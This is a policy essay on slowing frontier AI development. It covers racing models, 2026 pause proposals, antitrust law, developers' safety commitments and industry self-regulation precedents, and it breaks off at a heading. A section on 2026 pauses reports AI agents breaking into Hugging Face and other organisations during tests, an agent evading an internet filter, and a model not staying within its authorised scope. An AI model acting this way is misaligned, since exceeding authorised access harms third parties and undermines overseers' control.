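The trust levels in the table are low because the example assumes a hazard so deadly that almost any chance of avoiding it is worth taking. With a hazard of 0.6 and a two-year delay, the firms need 38% trust. When companies disagree about how dangerous AI is, the ones that see less danger need more reassurance before they stop, and a company that thinks the hazard is smaller than its own gain from progress won't stop at all.

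### Pausing and starting again

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can resume development after a pause, as a real AI company can with a training run. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, and the danger depends on how far the best technology is ahead of it. Under what they call pacing, a firm that is ahead of its rival advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. A firm that is behind always races. If both firms are at the safety level, they advance no faster than safety does.

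For example, suppose that both firms' profits grow 25% a year when they advance together at full speed, and that safety work advances half as fast. Slowing to the pace of safety work lowers their annual growth by 12.5 percentage points. They are therefore better off slowing down together if racing carries a constant hazard above 12.5% a year, but they won't necessarily do so. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and racing stops being one only at high risk. No government enforces restraint in this example, so each firm slows down because of what it expects the other to do.

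Secrecy makes a coordinated slowdown harder. AI companies use their systems internally before releasing them, and when rivals see each other's progress only after a lag, a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. The model also assumes that safety knowledge arrives by itself, regardless of who funds the research, which is optimistic because each developer has little reason to fund it.

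### One company's restraint

A company that can't get an agreement could slow down alone and hope that others follow. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up. When one developer drops back, the others become more likely to win the prize for arriving early. They have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for care. But if there are at least two of them left, the contest between those two becomes tighter, and a month's head start moves the odds more. With N developers, a prize Π and a business B that every survivor keeps, a small step back by one developer makes the others slow down only if

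Π/B > N(N − 2)

With two developers, this always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the business, and with four, more than eight times. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times the business, so with three developers a small act of restraint changes nothing.

A large cut by one developer does help. If one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the level a common rule would set, the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three followed the rule, the risk would be 6%. Most of the fall to 57% comes from the first developer's own cut, which almost removes one source of danger. On Gan's figures, the risk would be 61% even if the rivals hadn't slowed at all. The cautious developer achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring, but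 its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%.

The models differ partly because they treat restraint differently. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a company that slows down has more left to spend on safety, so it also becomes safer. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of compute, and the chips freed by slowing down go to serving customers. Gan's developers also choose one research share for the whole period, so none can wait to see what another does.

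Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, but the larger difference from Gan's model is where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, only the most advanced technology creates danger, so the last firm still racing can end it by stopping. Gan adds up the danger from every developer, so each can remove only its own part. The first assumption fits better if the main fear is that the most capable model escapes human control. The second fits better if any of several models could cause the disaster, and in that case one company's example matters much less.

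Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common pace, even without a limit on speed, if they all published their capability findings right away. No developer could get ahead, and each would be fully exposed to the danger its own research increased. But this would be a poor plan, because companies would have to publish everything immediately, and foreign rivals, which this part of Gan's model leaves out, could read it too.

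### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support.

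Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed unilaterally to having the evaluators and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators might help rivals learn sooner whether a company has slowed down, if they are allowed to share that information, but their presence doesn't oblige any company to slow down.

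Each company needs to know whether its rivals would really stop. Endorsements of a slowdown are weak evidence of this, because a company that planned to keep racing would also have a reason to praise restraint in others. The September 29 accord, which President Trump signed with the heads of six companies, including Nvidia, does not give them that assurance, because it is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development.

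A workable limit would have to specify something that outsiders can check. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares options proposed by the AI Futures Project. One would pause work on improving frontier models and use all compute to serve customers. To enforce it, inspectors would have to confirm that no chips are training or improving models. Another would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Inspectors would then have to decide what counts as safety research, and companies would have a strong incentive to define it broadly. A third would require companies to use nine-month-old models for AI research. The most direct option would cap the existential risk each company creates at, for example, 1% a month, but nobody knows how to measure that risk.

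The length of the slowdown also matters. Amodei suggests that it could give developers a year or two for safety work. In Gan's scenario, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This takes at least 17 months, even with every chip devoted to safety. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, which limits how late each advance can arrive. Gan finds that a developer can respect both the cap and this time limit only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a year or two may not be enough.

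### Would an agreement be legal?

An agreement to slow down could violate American competition law, which forbids many agreements among competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and plain agreements to restrict output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

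A joint limit on research makes customers wait longer for better products, even though it doesn't set a price. The Justice Department challenged something similar in 1969, when it sued the leading American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled. AI companies would say that they were delaying a danger rather than a safety improvement, but good intentions may not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court refused to accept as a defence the claim that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

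Companies may lawfully match what their rivals do if each decides to separately. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need nothing more, since each acts on what it observes. Real companies would probably have to talk to settle on a pace, and exchange information to check that others were keeping to it. A court could treat either the talks or the exchange of information as evidence of an agreement.

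Cooperation on safety methods is easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan cites 2025 Justice Department guidance on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts apply the more lenient rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards. Such projects are still subject to antitrust law, and a cap on each company's own research might not qualify. Gan also reports that the law firm Crowell & Moring sees possible antitrust concerns even in the accord's regular meetings on safety standards. Congress could remove most of the difficulty by imposing the limit itself, since antitrust law governs private agreements, or by exempting a defined agreement.

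### Is a slowdown a cartel?

Critics suspect that safety is a pretext. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

The models partly support the critics' concern. Gan's common rule sets the pace that is best for the developers as a group, which is also the pace a cartel would choose. A price-fixing cartel profits by taking money from its customers, whereas Gan's developers profit because they are less likely to destroy their own businesses. But Gan's racing model contains no prices or demand, so it can't show that customers would be better off. Gan distinguishes agreements on research pace or safety standards from agreements on prices or output, and concedes that the model does not prove an antitrust exemption harmless.

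Customers would certainly lose something in a slowdown. In Gan's study of risk ceilings, the policy of its kind that keeps both the risk cap and the deadline with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months devoted entirely to safety research. Under it, customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is much less productive than expected, they lose 13% under another policy, which leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. These losses are well worth accepting if the danger is anywhere near as great as Gan assumes, but if it is tiny, customers gain very little in return. The leading companies would still get a break from competition.

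Whether a limit hurts newcomers depends on how it is designed. A rule that holds every company to the same research share keeps companies in their current order, and a costly inspection system could keep small companies out altogether. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the leader pauses and the company behind is free to catch up. A limit that applied only at the frontier would therefore answer much of the complaint about barriers to entry. But the leader, whose agreement matters most, would have to give up its lead.

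## How well have developers kept the promises they made on their own?

A company deciding whether to slow down has to guess whether its rivals would keep their word. Its best evidence is how well AI companies have kept the safety promises they have made since 2023. A promise is better evidence if it is precise enough to break, if outsiders can check it and if keeping it requires a sacrifice. Most of these promises required little sacrifice at first, so the most useful evidence is what companies did when some of them began to require more.

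### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included searching their models for dangerous behaviour, labelling AI-generated sound and images, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

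Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on them. They gave a company a point only if the company itself had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it was doing what it had promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%.

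Companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps sell them. The average score for protecting model weights, which costs money and attracts few customers, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92% for labelling, is inflated because companies that made no sound or images got full marks. The average for the eight that made them was 84%.

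A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. For example, it may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. But outsiders can't tell, because the White House set up no way to monitor the companies. Some promises were also too vague to break, such as the one to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues couldn't observe what the companies would have done without the promises, so even OpenAI's 83% may partly reflect normal business practice.

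### From Seoul to safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

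In a typical framework, a company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It tests its models for them and promises stricter safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security against theft. Companies can adopt such a framework without agreeing on how soon models will become dangerous, because the stricter safeguards apply only once a model crosses a threshold.

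Much then depends on how a company defines its thresholds and who decides that a model has crossed one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

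Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' documents rather than their conduct, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But inexperience can't fully explain the low scores, because a framework that combined the best of what the twelve companies already promise would score 54%. Most of the companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and a company can't break a promise worded that way. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, but each company still writes its own.

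The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, collects evidence on more than 30 indicators from public sources and a questionnaire, and independent experts grade each company in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from far more capable systems. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and on what the companies choose to disclose.

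### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The promise was expensive because every developer was short of chips. It gave a specific figure, but only people inside the company could check whether OpenAI kept it.

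*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. By then, the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it, less than a year into the four-year period. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) puts the team's share at 1% to 2%.

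That figure may not be comparable with the pledge, which covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one, so a share of 1% to 2% would not by itself prove a breach. The refused requests and the early disbanding of the team are better evidence that OpenAI did not keep its promise.

### A pledge to pause

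Anthropic met the first demanding requirement of its own policy when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and it says the policy led it to develop better filters. But that same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of theft. When a company relaxes a standard just before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because it had learned something new or because it couldn't meet the original standard in time.

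Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In version 3.0, it stopped describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier wording implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic still promises, whatever its rivals do, to keep its ASL-3 protections and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry.

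Competition was the main reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

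Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. It can't show that the biological risk is low, because its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, or that it is high, because laboratory trials are slow and their results have been ambiguous. It had hoped to use such evidence to persuade governments to act, but governments have moved slowly. Some safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

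Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment had always been conditional, and that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was binding.

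The two policies differ most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if rivals fell short. Under the new one, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and promises to match its competitors' stronger ones if it has strong evidence that every competitor can contain the risk. AI companies know little about one another's internal safeguards, so Anthropic may end up keeping the ones it starts with.

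Anthropic also promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead, but only while it believes its lead is significant, which is when it has the least to lose from a delay. Both promises apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that a model does not meet the doubling test if it only keeps progress from slowing.

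The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge, but came to think that honesty about the constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They are probably right, but neither version of the policy gives rivals much reassurance. Anthropic writes that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race on, has not yet arisen. It therefore dropped the pledge before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

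### Matching a careless rival

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism despite these promises.

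The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a second dangerous system adds less danger when people who want to misuse one can already get it. OpenAI could therefore meet this condition most easily when the danger was already high. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks against those of competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Every other developer's safeguards would then fall toward those of the least careful one, even if each stayed slightly stronger.

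### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work, apparently without any government order. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Posts by the two companies and reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters describe what the companies then held back.

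| When (2026) | What the company held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 | The Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's finding that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking abilities |
| August | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | The breaches of three organisations |
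| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot |
| September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

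These measures placed a burden on OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, which continues after training resumes. The two-week pause was probably a smaller burden. On Gan's figures, if a developer level with two rivals fell two weeks behind them, its chance of winning would drop from 33.3% to about 32.5%, and OpenAI paused only part of its training.

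The companies may also have acted out of self-interest. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet. The break-in could also have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Both companies are also preparing to sell shares to the public. The broadcaster KSL reported that some critics saw their chief executives' calls for a slowdown as an attempt to please investors and get ahead of the midterm elections.

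The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like self-restraint, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before any customer could. In April 2026, before the summer's incidents became public, Anthropic had also limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. But by September, OpenAI was under investigation and had just had another incident, so we can't tell from this decision what it would do without that pressure. The pauses mostly show that developers will stop for a while when a failure is visible and people can trace it to them. None of the four was a long delay over a danger that the company had only forecast, which is the kind of restraint that puts a developer at a large disadvantage in the race models.

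Outsiders also have trouble checking how complete a pause is. Safety frameworks mostly cover what a company does before deploying a model, but these incidents happened during training and testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now describes safeguards for those earlier stages, starting with isolated environments for models under research. Employees are best placed to say whether such safeguards work. In October, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information.

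### What a company's legal form changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's main business has been one since October 2025. Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where many American companies register, generally have to serve its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. A board that delayed a profitable model for safety reasons would therefore have a stronger legal defense if investors sued.

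The law permits such a decision but hardly compels it. It doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and courts defer to well-informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not members of the public who fear a catastrophe. To sue, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, a stake worth $2 million if that is less. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had done so.

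Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further, because it affects who sits on the board. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors and are meant to elect a majority eventually. The board must also consult the trust before it changes the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs its approval. But the right to be consulted does not let the trust block a change to the policy, and Anthropic removed its pause pledge while the trust was in place. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

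Some sceptics argue that legal structure hardly matters because only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Frontier models cost billions of dollars to develop, and the investors and large technology companies that supply the money and chips prefer developers that promise the highest return. They expect a developer that gives up profit for safety to lose its funding and then its researchers, and a more commercial rival to take its place. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and his staff, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days.

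This argument explains why companies struggle to sustain restraint that loses them money, but it doesn't show that they never accept a loss. Investors also lose money from lawsuits and disasters, so even a company that cares only about profit will sometimes pause. Anthropic also put business at risk in early 2026 when, in a dispute with the Department of War, it refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Arbel mentions this dispute as an example of the government's power as a customer. Yet Anthropic made much the same argument as the sceptics when it explained why it could no longer promise to pause. It said that a developer that stops alone loses its place at the frontier, and therefore its influence on safety.

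## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

AI companies wrote their own promises and judged whether they had kept them. An industry can go further by creating a body that sets rules for its members, checks whether they comply and punishes those that don't. American nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers have tried some version of this, with very different results.

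Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems that self-regulation schemes face. Careless companies have a strong reason to join, because membership makes them look careful (adverse selection). Members can skip the work if nobody checks it (moral hazard). Companies that stay out still benefit if the industry's reputation improves (free-riding).

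### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the owners of other nuclear plants realised that one company's accident could shut them all down, because the country could get its electricity from other sources. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that the plant owners pay for. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes INPO's surprising success.

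INPO sends teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other operators, to assess each plant's workers, equipment, procedures and management. By 2010, it had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews, an average of over 16 per plant (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). INPO grades each plant from one (best) to five and briefs the company's chief executive in front of the managers responsible.

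The chief executives meet behind closed doors once a year and see every company's grade by name. One of them told Rees that those with top grades "puff up" while those with fours and fives sit uneasily through a frank discussion of their problems. He called it "management by embarrassment". Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one utility said in the same article that he always knew what was going on at his two reactors, but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

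INPO does not publish its reports. At first it sent them to every company in the industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. But Rees read dozens of these reports and found them so tactful that they were evasive, because chief executives were nervous about a blunt report getting out. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, which James Ellis, who later ran INPO, said made discussions more candid. Ellis also listed insurance rates among the reasons INPO works, since a poor grade can raise an operator's premium. Membership is voluntary in theory, but the blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

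American nuclear plants became much more reliable. Taylor and Wolak report that they produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. The United States has had no comparable accident since, but it has had at least one near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had caught it.

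INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement, because other things changed at the same time. The government tightened its oversight, and a joint research institute developed safety guidelines for the whole industry. Companies that ran many plants took over from companies that ran one or two. Some states began to reward owners whose plants ran more of the time. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

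The government also stood behind INPO, through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can order them to close. The NRC was involved even in the most famous example of INPO's power, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly found that managers there were not enforcing standards. Stern words from INPO's president to the owner's chief executive did not solve the problem. INPO then set up a panel of industry executives, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted. But the NRC had ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant was still closed when the old managers left, so we can't tell whether INPO could have forced them out on its own.

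Arbel uses the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, to argue that a safety culture can come before safety regulation. INPO did introduce particular practices before the government required them, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was four years older than INPO and already had the power to close any member's plant.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Americans also blamed the rest of the chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that its members ratified in October 1989 and had to adopt to stay in the association.

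The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. The codes required certain practices but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

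Unlike INPO, Responsible Care covered only part of its industry, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used the toxic-release reports that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996.

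Companies with dirtier plants than others of their size and type were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but progress sped up after 1990 only because non-members improved faster, while members continued at their old pace.

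These results don't prove that joining made companies worse. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly or already made the easiest cuts. Companies that found pollution hard to reduce may also have joined to get help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to address this last problem by looking at each company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join. The owner's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with non-members gives a fairer estimate, as long as cleaner methods don't spread from one plant to another.

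An early version of their study found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and some of its calculations showed a 7% to 9% increase in toxic air pollution. The version published in 2013 found that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The size of the effect depends on the method, but neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

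Self-regulation may, however, reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in a self-regulation program prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The paper estimated that even this smaller reduction would be worth about $180 million a year.

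Because self-assessment had been weak, the association required independent auditors to certify its members from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

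The auditors may have had little effect because they certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, and did not hold it to any level of emissions. The programme also had less left to add. By 2002, when the association announced the change, American law already covered 75% of what Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13% in 1988.

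Responsible Care did also help the industry by reducing the damage that one company's accident did to others' share prices. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, a typical accident lowered the share prices of companies in the same line of business by about 0.3% over the next five days. After Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1%. Once Responsible Care was in place, it was negligible.

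Barnett and King suggest that investors and the public reacted more calmly because members had opened their plants to visitors, explained the risks and coordinated their response to accidents. The calmer reaction followed accidents at member companies, but other companies benefited whether or not they had joined, which gave them a reason to stay out.

These studies point to a serious weakness in relying on reputation. A shared bad name gives companies a reason to clean up, but also a reason to improve their public relations. If the public relations work, the pressure to clean up falls. King and Lenox observe that fishermen who overfish can't solve their problem this way, because better public relations won't bring back the fish.

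The government regulated chemical plants, but no agency enforced the codes of the Responsible Care programme. The association could not easily have imposed strong penalties itself, because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

### Stockbrokers and the law

American stockbrokers regulate themselves under a federal statute. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, after the 1929 crash, but thousands of small dealers traded outside the stock exchanges and the SEC could not watch them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed dealers to form associations that would discipline their own members under the SEC's supervision. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

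The dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007, it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members, but nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or suspend those that break the rules, or expel them, which bars them from doing business with the public.

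The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and it can overturn FINRA's penalties, remove its officers or revoke its registration. In November 2024, a federal appeals court decided in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, shows that strong legal powers are not enough. It owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar and earned the difference between their buying and selling prices. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛. Sticking to even eighths kept the gap between the two prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares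 would have paid dealers at least $250 instead of $125.

After newspapers reported the study, dealers in several of the largest stocks suddenly began to use odd eighths. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 firms, which settled. In 1996, the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to police the dealers and had allowed them too much influence over its affairs. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry at least half of the seats on its board. It also separated its regulatory work from running the market.

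Evidence on how well FINRA's system protects customers today is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing the records that made this study possible. Because membership is compulsory, nobody can say how advisers would behave without FINRA.

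### Which conditions made the difference?

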